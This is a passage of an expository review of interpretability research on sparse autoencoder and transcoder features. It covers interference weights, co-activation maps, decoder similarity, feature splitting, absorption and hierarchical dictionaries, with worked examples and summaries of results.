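Removing virtual weights one at a time would show directly which ones matter, but a large model has far too many. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out a separate weight for every pair of items that can interact, whether input tokens, positions, features or output tokens. The 4,096 features and 4,096 output tokens alone form 16.8 million pairs. Including the connections through the four attention heads, the total is about 331 million weights, roughly 100 times the number of original parameters. The expanded model gives the same outputs as the original if the researchers add back the transcoder's error.

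These weights were measured for effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the model's loss on average. A weight with negative helpfulness is harmful, because the model predicts better without it.

For a weight $w$ from a source with activity $s$ to the score of an output token $j$, the estimate of effectiveness is

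$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j\,(1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. This explains how a large weight can do almost nothing. If the source's activity is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0008, some 600 times less, because the other contributions to the output have already made that token implausible.

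In one real case, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible upper-case continuations. The connection to "utions" runs directly from one token to another, so errors in the transcoder can't explain it.

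Large weights can be helpful or misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful because they promote fragments of Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, they promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but doesn't fully separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

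Another feature fires strongly only on line breaks in certain blocks of computer code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but these are misleading because other positional contributions, arriving through attention, nearly cancel them. The weight from the line-break token is positive but small. The feature's most effective weights are negative and come from other kinds of blank space. Attention excites the feature on both line breaks and other blank space, and the negative weights keep it off on most of these tokens. An interpreter who listed only what excites this feature would miss how it distinguishes a line break from a space.

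### How many connections matter

In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful. In every family of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, and the least effective barely affected the loss.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with the least effective. The trained model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, which the paper rounds to 0.1. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss far more at every stage. But even with the least effective weights removed first, the model's predictions were much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, which is roughly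 the original number of parameters.

Many useful weights are therefore left over. The researchers measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights, each over a billion tokens. Nearly half (47.6%) had a positive average, and the share was still in the tens of percent after they excluded weights whose positive average could have been due to chance. Under a looser standard, keeping just enough weights to account for 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 2.4% of them, or 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Removing many weights at once could also have effects that these measurements of single weights don't capture.

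The model has only one layer, and some of its transcoder features still respond to several unrelated things. The researchers say their measurements don't scale well to the largest models, so further work on stand-ins that need less computation, such as ERA and TWERA, may be useful. In the small model, effectiveness and a version of ERA gave quite similar results. This supports using co-activation as a rough guide, though TWERA still has problems with rare and inhibitory connections.

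### From a list of connections to a description

A relational description of a feature needs evidence that each connection matters, such as how often both features are active together or how much the output changes when the connection is removed. Listing the feature's strongest connections is not enough, because some of them do nothing. For example, "X raises V by 1.5" is true of the weights, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do on "#" or "grass".

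Interference links cause a further problem for definitions by role. Under Lewis's method, every true claim about a feature's links can help to single it out, including claims about useless links. Olah and colleagues trained a simple copying network twice, from different random starting points. The weights that did the copying were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. If larger models behave the same way, a definition that includes interference links would fit a feature in one network but not its counterpart in a retrained copy.

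Some interpreters may still want to include interference weights. They are real connections, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. Block's broad notion of a role would also allow links that ordinary text never uses. Olah and colleagues think that researchers who study whether a model's goals are safe can probably ignore interference weights, but they say this needs serious scrutiny.

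Even without interference, a feature's description may be long. Each feature in the one-layer model has 29,696 weights attached to it: 25,600 from tokens and positions, including those that pass through attention, and 4,096 to output tokens. If the 2.4% of weights that account for most of the helpfulness were spread evenly across features, each feature would have about 700 links worth listing. Turner and colleagues suspect that better ways of ranking weights won't shorten such lists much and that researchers need different units. For example, if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, one link from a group could replace hundreds of links from individual tokens.

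## Maps of features that are active together

An interpreter can also find a feature's neighbors without looking at weights, by recording which other features tend to be active on the same text. TWERA uses these statistics to rescale virtual weights. A co-activation map uses only the statistics, showing each feature as a point and drawing a line between any two features that are active together often enough.

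### From counts to a map

To build a map, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text and, for each pair of features, counts the passages where both are active. Common features are often active in the same passage by chance, so the researcher adjusts each count for how often the two features are active overall. The researcher then removes links below a cutoff and uses a clustering algorithm to sort the features into groups.

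The choice of adjustment affects which features end up as neighbors. Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 passages, feature P fires on 1,000, feature Q fires on 50, and both fire on 45. The Jaccard similarity divides the joint count by the number of passages on which at least one of them fires. The overlap coefficient divides it by the count of the rarer feature:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{45}{1000 + 50 - 45} \approx 0.045 \qquad\qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{45}{50} = 0.90$$

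With a cutoff of 0.1, P and Q are neighbors on the overlap map but not on the Jaccard map. Jaccard is high only when two features fire on nearly the same passages. Overlap is high whenever the rarer feature fires mostly where the other one does, so it would be high for P and Q if Q were a narrower version of P.

But overlap also links features that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose feature R fires on 9,000 of the passages, as a feature for commas might. Even if R is unrelated to Q, it will fire on about 45 of Q's 50 passages, for an overlap of 0.90 again. The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two on-off records, corrects for this:

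$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of passages on which both features fire, $m_{00}$ the number on which neither fires, $m_{10}$ the number on which only the first fires, and $m_{01}$ the number on which only the second fires. Another correction is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which $m_{11}$ exceeds the count expected by chance. For P and Q, the count expected by chance is about 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.1.

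| Measure | P and Q | R and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Phi | 0.19 | 0 |
| z-score | 19 | 0 |

The last two measures both show that R and Q are unrelated. For P and Q, phi measures how strong the association is, while the z-score measures how unlikely it is to be due to chance. With ten times as much text in the same proportions, phi would still be 0.19, but the z-score would rise to about 60.

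Which features count as active together also depends on the size of the passage. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) maps the features that Gemma-2-2B uses on a biology textbook at four scales. It counts a feature as present in a sentence if the feature's highest activity there passes a threshold, and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it is present in any sentence of it. Two features that never appear in the same sentence can therefore be neighbors on the chapter-level map. Similarly, the two Arabic-script features that each respond to one token of a two-token letter are never active on the same token, but they are active in the same passage.

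### Feature families

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used co-activation to find "feature families", each consisting of a broad feature and the narrower ones that fire alongside it. They trained their SAEs on an OpenAI model's embeddings of the abstracts of about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers. Each embedding represents a whole abstract as one vector, so two features are active together if they are active on the same abstract.

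O'Neill and colleagues divide the joint count $C_{ij}$ by the number of abstracts $f_i$ on which feature *i* is active:

$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i}$$

The result depends on which feature is *i*. For P and Q, it is 0.045 if *i* is P and 0.90 if *i* is Q. The method discards values below 0.1 and reduces the rest to a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the largest total value that connects the features without forming a loop. Each link becomes an arrow from the feature that fires more often to the one that fires less often.

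A depth-first search then starts at a root feature, which has no arrow leading into it. It follows one branch to its end, returns to the last fork and takes the next branch. All the features it reaches form a family. The researchers then remove the parent features, rebuild the tree and search again, for three rounds in all, to find smaller families inside the larger ones. A typical family has five to seven members. One from the astronomy papers, labeled "Machine Learning", includes features for deep learning, transformers, Gaussian processes and regression analysis.

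O'Neill and colleagues checked whether the families are real clusters by reordering the table of joint counts so that members of each family were adjacent. If they are, the counts should be high in square blocks along the diagonal and low elsewhere. The table below gives the ratio of the average inside the blocks to the average outside, first for the counts and then for a version that weights each joint activation by its strength. The last column compares how often a parent fires with its children to how often the children fire with one another.

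| Papers | Features in dictionary | Active per abstract | Counts, in-block to off-block | Strength, in-block to off-block | Parent–child to child–child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 16 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 10.99 |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 32 | 4.72 | 5.87 | 11.75 |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 64 | 2.0 | 3.05 | 6.87 |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 16 | 8.35 | 0.89 | 2.44 |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 32 | 7.33 | 1.07 | 3.5 |
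| Computer science | 9,216 | 64 | 1.78 | 2.57 | 1.22 |

The first ratio is above 1 for every dictionary, partly because the families were built from the same counts. Families built from shuffled data would show how large this effect is. In the two smaller computer science dictionaries, the clustering disappears when the counts are weighted by strength. The last column is more informative about the shape of a family. In astronomy, children fire with their parent about seven to twelve times as often as with one another, so most siblings are linked only through the parent.

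O'Neill and colleagues also had GPT-4o write one description for each family, then use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The typical F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.73 and 0.86. They describe the low-scoring families as mostly spurious. Depending on the dictionary, 23% to 41% of features belonged to a family that passed their quality test.

### Whether features that fire together point the same way

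Two features can also be neighbors if their decoder vectors point in similar directions, which is usually measured by cosine similarity. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether features that fire together also have similar decoder directions.

*The Geometry of Concepts* clusters about 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by whether they tend to fire in the same 256-token blocks of text, without using the features' directions. The text came from 50,000 documents in the Pile, a large public collection. The paper calls the clusters lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe divided into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. These labels come from the Pile's record of each document's source, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation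 of a single feature.

Li and colleagues tested in two ways whether the lobes match the features' directions. First, they clustered the features again by cosine similarity and measured how well a feature's lobe predicts its new cluster. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. Second, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector, and it beat a classifier trained on random vectors by 74 standard deviations. Of the five adjustments they tried, phi matched the directions best, but all five found the lobe for code and mathematics.

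These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two kinds of neighbor correspond. With thousands of features, even a loose association lies many standard deviations from chance, just as the z-score of P and Q grows with the amount of text. Li and colleagues also compared individual features and found that pairs with similar decoder vectors had higher phi coefficients than random pairs. The difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12.

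O'Neill and colleagues also looked for clusters in their decoder vectors and found no meaningful ones. The two results are compatible, since Li and colleagues found the match for a few very large groups, and a family has only about six members. The two studies also used different kinds of model. An interpreter who knows that a feature belongs to the code and mathematics lobe can say roughly where its direction lies, but the features most often active with it may not be its nearest neighbors by direction.

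### What each kind of neighbor reveals

Decoder similarity reflects a feature's effects. Two features in one layer with the same decoder direction excite and inhibit the same later features in the same proportions. Co-activation depends instead on when features fire.

Decoder similarity and activation similarity can differ widely, as the invented network shows. Suppose we add a feature S that has the same decoder vector as X but fires only on a third input token, "&". Then the cosine similarity of X and S is 1, but they are never active together. X and U are both active on "#" and nowhere else, yet nothing requires their decoder vectors to be similar. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) contains a general proof that the two kinds of similarity can vary independently, even in an SAE that rebuilds its input exactly.

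An unnamed feature's neighbors by co-activation suggest what kind of text it belongs to. For example, a feature whose top examples look unrelated may still fire mostly alongside features from the code and mathematics lobe. Its neighbors by direction, even those that never fire in the same passage, suggest what it contributes when it fires. A feature with many close neighbors by direction may also be one of a series that covers a continuous range of values. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how a dictionary could cover such a range with many features that point in nearly the same direction. In the SAEs it examines, decoder vectors have closer neighbors than random vectors would, but few have extremely close ones, except in the image model Inception-v1.

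Decoder similarity can be computed from the weights alone, which is one reason *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses it to compare dictionaries. But it can mislead. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents *SAE Semantic Explorer*, a tool that displays Gemma-2-2B's features by direction. Searching for "fox" across the layers consistently turned up features for Fox News with "wolf" as the nearest neighbor, probably because of the animal's name. A reader who knew only that such a feature was close to "wolf" would guess wrongly about where it fires. Yan and colleagues also found that the usual way of flattening such maps to two dimensions can separate two features that are each other's nearest neighbors in the original space.

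The decoder vector also doesn't show when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' dictionaries, the average cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.57. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an SAE learns the correct decoder direction for a known feature but almost never activates that feature, because other features outcompete it.

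### Testing a group by intervening on it

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built small co-activation maps from single prompts and tested whether the groups of features in them affect the model's answers. For a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three worked examples, they took the five most active features at each token in each layer of Gemma-2-2B. They linked features in neighboring layers whose activity across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9, and removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text. They treated each remaining connected set of features as a candidate module.

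The linking rule is loose because two features that fire only on the word "China" in a prompt have a correlation of 1, whatever else they respond to in other text. Deng and colleagues therefore switched off each candidate and measured how much the model's prediction changed. For most prompts, only two or three candidates had a large effect. When they switched off the module for one country and amplified the module for another, the model answered about the second country 96% of the time on average. Using only the most influential single feature worked 83% of the time, so the group carried information that its strongest member lacked.

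The automatic labels would not have identified these modules. None of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. This is some of the best evidence that companions can help where a label fails. But the researchers chose the modules partly by hand, on three tasks with few examples each, and the method worked less well elsewhere. For verb transformations such as forming the past tense, swapping one verb for another succeeded 48% of the time, and swapping one transformation for another succeeded only 23% of the time.

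Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to neurons in a much larger study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, using ten million prompts and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted only the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated influence on the predicted token, rather than every active neuron. They linked two neurons if the pair appeared together at least five times and with a z-score of at least 8, and then searched for communities of tightly linked neurons.

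One community has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". Removing this community greatly changed most predictions after "an". When the researchers kept these six neurons and four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts, and removed the rest of the neurons in those layers, the predictions stayed close to the original. Removing any one of the six barely changed the predictions, so testing neurons one at a time would not have revealed the group's effect. Across new prompts, the communities accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in 3.3%. Many predictions may depend on computations that are not concentrated in a few neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

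### What joint activity cannot show

Without an intervention, a co-activation map shows only correlations. A shared cause can produce these, as "#" does for X and U. The arrows in O'Neill and colleagues' families run from common features to rare ones and don't show which feature influences which. To trace influence, Winnicki and colleagues built a second graph that uses a transcoder to show how features in one layer support features in the next.

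The map also depends on the text used to make it. Li and colleagues would presumably not have found a lobe for code and mathematics in text that contained neither. O'Neill and colleagues found ten pairs of features, one from each field's dictionary, that pointed in almost the same direction but had unrelated labels, such as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". The two features in a pair may be the same direction, labeled differently because the papers differed. A feature definition that includes a claim about co-activation therefore has to specify the text as well.

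The map also depends on the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different features, and that their features match less well as the dictionaries grow. A feature's neighbors in one dictionary may have no exact counterparts in another.

Some maps also exclude the features that most need describing. O'Neill and colleagues built families only from features whose labels already predicted their activity well. Winnicki and colleagues kept only features with a visible biological concept, and Yan and colleagues retrieved features by their written descriptions. These filters make the maps easier to read, but they would exclude most unnamed features. The methods of Deng and Shilov don't require a label, so they are better suited to describing unnamed features.

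Features that do the same job in different contexts are the hardest case, because they may never be active together. S does the same job for "&" that X does for "#", but the map would not link them however much text it covered. Comparing causal effects doesn't necessarily help. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines a causal similarity that compares, input by input, how two features change the model's output. In the simplest case, where a feature's effect on the output is linear and the same on every input, this similarity can't exceed the features' co-activation similarity. X and S would therefore score 0, even though each would have exactly the same effect in the other's place. To find such a pair, an interpreter has to compare their decoder vectors or their outgoing links, neither of which requires the two features to be active on the same text.

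## Feature splitting and hierarchies

In the co-activation example, feature Q could be a narrower version of feature P, which fires on nearly all of Q's passages and on many others. Researchers also find such pairs by comparing dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same layer of a network. One feature in the smaller dictionary often corresponds to several narrower features in the larger one, a pattern called feature splitting.

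### One family at two sizes

Bricken and colleagues first reported splitting in 2023, when they compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same small model. For example, the dictionary of 512 features has a single base64 feature, which fires on all the tokens of a base64 string and promotes short, random-looking tokens such as "zc" and "ZY". The dictionary of 4,096 features has three base64 features. One responds to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ASCII text.

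Even in a random string, a digit carries some information about the next token, so treating letters and digits differently can help the network predict it. The tokenizer merges neighboring digits, so the token "8" can't follow the token "7", because the two would have become "78". The ASCII feature was harder to understand. At first it seemed to fire on some base64 strings and not on others, with no visible pattern.

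Features within one dictionary can also divide up a concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that respond to a token's first letter. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, they found separate features for words that begin with "l" and words that begin with "L". To detect such splits automatically, they trained two classifiers for each letter, one on the single most useful feature and one on the two most useful. If the second feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the pair as a split. L passed this test, but N did not.

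### Describing a feature as a narrower version of another

A researcher who had not worked out the ASCII pattern could still have described that feature as a narrower version of the base64 feature. This description can be checked without a label. The narrow feature should fire almost only where the broad one fires, and its decoder vector should point in a similar direction, so that it has similar effects.

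Both claims are necessary. In the invented network, U fires only on "#" and Z fires on "#" and "grass", so the inputs that activate U are a subset of those that activate Z. But this doesn't determine the direction of U's decoder vector. If U promoted an unrelated token, it would make little sense to call it a narrower version of Z. Zhang and colleagues define concepts as sets of inputs and order them by which sets contain which others. They point out that the resulting hierarchy reflects what the SAE learned and need not match human categories.

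The description also has to distinguish a feature from its siblings. All three features in the larger dictionary are narrower versions of the base64 feature, and under Lewis's rules a description that fits all three doesn't name any of them. For the digit feature, adding the tokens it fires on solves this, since "the narrower version that fires on digits" fits only one of the three. For the ASCII feature, an interpreter would have to add something else, such as the tokens it promotes or the features it excites.

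### How a specific feature takes over from a general one

A narrow feature can also replace a broad one on some inputs, so that the two never fire together. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. To show how it happens, they made synthetic activations from four known features, each with its own direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. The general feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. Each input was the sum of the directions of the features present in it.

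The researchers trained an SAE with four features on 100 million of these inputs. When the true features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then changed one of the specific features so that it appeared only when the general one did, still in 5% of the inputs. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features, but its general feature now fired only when the specific one was absent, and its specific feature had a decoder vector that combined the general and specific directions.

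The sparsity penalty explains this result. Call the general direction *g* and the specific direction *s*. The input contains *g* alone 20% of the time and *g* + *s* 5% of the time. Consider a family of SAEs that differ only in a number δ between 0 and 1:

| SAE feature | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Activity on *g* | Activity on *g* + *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | *g* − δ*s* | *g* | 1 | 1 − δ |
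| Specific | *s* | *s* + δ*g* | 0 | 1 |

On *g* + *s*, the rebuilt vector is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s$$

This is exactly right for every δ, so the penalty for errors never favors one value over another. The total activity, which training also penalizes, does depend on δ:

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

With δ = 0, both features fire on *g* + *s* and the average is 0.30. With δ = 1, only the specific feature fires and the average is 0.25. Training therefore pushes δ toward 1, where the general feature never fires when the specific one is present. Some SAEs keep every decoder vector at length 1, so the specific feature would need an activity of √2 to contribute both directions. This raises the average for δ = 1 to about 0.27, still below 0.30.

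Full absorption relies on *s* never appearing without *g*. If *s* appeared alone, the SAE's specific feature would add a *g* that wasn't in the input. When Chanin and colleagues let the specific true feature appear alone 5% of the time, absorption was only partial. The SAE's general feature had an activity of 1.00 when the general true feature appeared alone and 0.67 when both true features were present.

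Absorption was also partial when the strength of the general true feature varied. A single decoder vector fixes the ratio of *g* to *s*, so the SAE used its general feature to make up the difference. The SAE's general feature had an activity of 0.22 when both true features were at full strength, 0.12 when the general true feature had a strength of 0.90, and zero when that strength was 0.75.

### Absorption in language models

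Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in real dictionaries, using the first-letter task. They needed a standard that didn't depend on any dictionary, so they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to recognize each letter.

In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one SAE feature seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although a probe for words beginning with S classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on "short" as the main feature was on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

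Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's tendency to answer "S" far more than removing any other feature did. This effect disappeared when the component along the probe's direction was removed first. The "short" feature therefore provided the first-letter information that the model used.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. These measurements probably underestimate how often absorption occurs, because they count a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. The method also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied information about the first letter to a later token.

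Because of absorption, a map that links features firing on the same token would not link the features for "short" and "starts with S", so a description of either feature based on that map would omit the other. The dictionary's weights can still show the relation. In the toy model, the specific feature's decoder vector contains some of *g*, and the general feature's encoder vector contains a negative amount of *s*. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this asymmetry to detect absorption, though it may also have other causes.

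Descriptions based on examples have the opposite problem. The examples for the "short" feature would all contain the word "short", but they would not show that the feature also supplies the word's first letter. Absorption might also explain why the main Arabic-script feature does not fire on "al-", but the gap alone does not establish this. A researcher would also have to show that the feature that fires in its place supplies the missing direction.

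### Dictionaries designed to contain hierarchies

Several kinds of SAE are designed to keep general features active. The best known is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. One version is trained to rebuild the input from its first 96 features alone, from its first 288 alone, and so on up to the full dictionary of 6,144. Suppose the general feature from the toy model is among the first 96 and the specific one is not. If the general feature were inactive on *g* + *s*, the first group could not rebuild *g*, and the extra error could outweigh the benefit of keeping that feature inactive.

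Another version nests the number of active features instead. The SAE has to rebuild the input from its 64 most active features, then from its 128 most active, and so on.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared both versions with four other kinds of SAE:

- a standard SAE that keeps only the 64 most active features on each input;
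- one that divides its features into separate groups with different sparsity penalties;
- one with a fixed tree of 361 general features, each with 16 specific ones below it;
- one that uses matching pursuit, adding one feature at a time to rebuild whatever is still missing.

They trained all six on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and from the language model Gemma 4 while it processed images, so their findings about which SAE works best may not hold for text.

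### What a good hierarchy requires

Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a hierarchy that runs from general features (parents) to specific ones (children). They measure each with a score. In the table, $a_p$ and $a_c$ are the activities of a parent and a child:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Each feature is interpretable | Average similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by activity |
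| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links in which the child has the higher interpretability score |
| Siblings resemble one another | Average cosine similarity between the images typical of each child |
| An active child implies an active parent | $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$ |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$ |
| An active parent often has an active child | $P(\text{some } a_c > 0 \mid a_p > 0)$ |
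| Parent and child activity rise together | Rank correlation of $a_p$ with the largest $a_c$, on inputs where some child is active |

The fifth requirement follows from the idea that evidence for a tennis serve is also evidence for tennis, so the "tennis" feature should be at least as active as the "tennis serve" feature. This holds only on average. For example, a model can be surer that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

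Three of the scores show what absorption does to the pair in Chanin and colleagues' toy model:

| Score | No absorption (δ = 0) | Partial (δ = 0.5) | Full (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active child implies active parent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parent at least as active as child | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Active parent has an active child | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Grandien and colleagues call it hard absorption when the child's activity switches the parent off. In soft absorption, the parent stays on but tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. A researcher who checked only whether features were on or off would miss soft absorption.

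The fifth score compares the activities of two features, which makes sense only if they share a scale, but each feature's scale is arbitrary. The rank correlation is less sensitive to scale and gives better evidence of soft absorption.

Most of these SAEs don't come with a hierarchy, so the researchers built one from 500,000 images and scored it on 500,000 others. They linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activity. If differences in strength are ignored, P would just qualify as a parent of Q, and so would R, the unrelated feature that fires on nearly everything. To exclude features like R, the researchers removed any feature whose children made up more than 5% of the dictionary. They also removed very small families and any direct link that duplicated a longer path.

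The 90% rule excludes pairs with full absorption, because the parent in such a pair is never active with the child. A high score on "active child implies active parent" therefore partly results from how the researchers built the hierarchy. When they instead linked features by the similarity of their activity patterns, this score was much lower, but the main differences between SAEs remained.

### Results on images

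The table shows the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues found in the dictionaries for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Features in hierarchy | Parents | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Separate groups | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
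| Fixed tree | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The standard SAE already contained sensible families of features, in which children were more specific than their parents and siblings were similar. But parents and children were inconsistent in strength, and an active parent rarely had an active child. Separate groups brought no improvement.

Nesting the sizes made activity more consistent, but the features were mostly abstract, and child features were not clearly more specific than their parents. Nesting the activity produced the only hierarchy with many features below the second level. However, about 1,700 of its features were active on mostly the same images as a sibling, so some may be duplicates.

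The fixed tree shows that features can fire in a hierarchy even when their meanings don't form one. The design required parents and children to fire together, but many of the children had no coherent theme, and parents usually scored as more specific than their children. By the same score, the child was more specific in 94% of links in the ImageNet hierarchy, which people built for image classes.

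Soft absorption occurred in every SAE with a hierarchy to score. The average correlation between parent and child activity was positive, but each SAE had a substantial number of families with a negative correlation. The likely cause is the sparsity pressure that all these SAEs share. The researchers suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent families might be more useful.

Some families also reflected the model the SAE was trained on. CLIP learns from images paired with captions, and one family in its dictionary had features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below a "pool" feature. A reader who knew only that a feature was a narrower version of "pool" would probably not expect it to be about billiards.

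### Features with more than one parent

Many hierarchical SAEs allow each feature only one parent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue that this leaves out relations that matter. Their method, AG-SAE, tests complete sets of parents instead of adding links one by one. A set has to pass three tests:

- all the parents are active on most tokens where the child is active;
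- together they account for the child's contribution to the rebuilt vector better than competing sets do, including smaller ones;
- the child still improves the reconstruction when the parents are already there.

The first test of AG-SAE used artificial data with 24 true features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered all 24 sets of parents and rejected 32 decoys. Two tree-based methods each recovered only two of the eight single-parent sets and none of the two-parent sets. They were bound to fail on the two-parent sets, since a tree can't give a feature two parents. Their failures on the single-parent sets are more informative, because a tree could have represented those.

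In layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, 1,670 of the 7,091 features with any parent (23.55%) had more than one. One such feature responds to references to an appellant (the person who brings an appeal) in litigation. Its three parents respond to expressions about appellate courts, to words like "appeal" and "appellant", and to terms for the parties in a lawsuit.

The child was active on 484 tokens, and all three parents were active together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. The description "active where these three features are all active" is therefore nearly exact, and it doesn't require a name for the child. No single parent was enough to identify the child, which was active on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent was. Shen and colleagues chose this case because its vocabulary was easy to read, so it isn't necessarily typical.

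In tests on new text, 97% of the parent-child relations sampled from AG-SAE remained predictive with several parents, compared with 35% for the best competing method. A language model that didn't know which method had produced a relation judged 75% of AG-SAE's relations meaningful, compared with 58%. These comparisons favor AG-SAE in one respect, because its training adds a penalty that pushes features toward the relations it has already selected. The penalty therefore helps create some of the structure that AG-SAE finds.

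Hierarchical dictionaries reduced absorption on text. On a standard test, the absorption rate was 51% for an ordinary SAE, 13% for a Matryoshka SAE and 9% for AG-SAE. One of the tree-based methods had a rate of 5%, but just 19% of its relations passed all of Shen and colleagues' checks, so low absorption doesn't guarantee a sound hierarchy.

About 65% of the active features in AG-SAE's dictionary had neither a parent nor a child, so an interpreter would have to rely on some other relation to describe them.

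### Whether families belong to the network

Shen and colleagues repeatedly retrained their dictionary on the same layer of the same model. The number of features with a parent rose from 3,125 to 7,091, while the share with several parents fell only from 25% to just under 24%. The stable share is weak evidence that some of the pattern comes from the network, but the number of families clearly depends on the dictionary.

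Splitting has two possible explanations. The network might have many specific features that a small dictionary merges because it has too few entries to represent them separately. Or the network might have a few basic features that a large dictionary combines so that fewer dictionary features are active at once. The base64 family fits the first explanation, since it is useful for the network to treat digits differently from letters.

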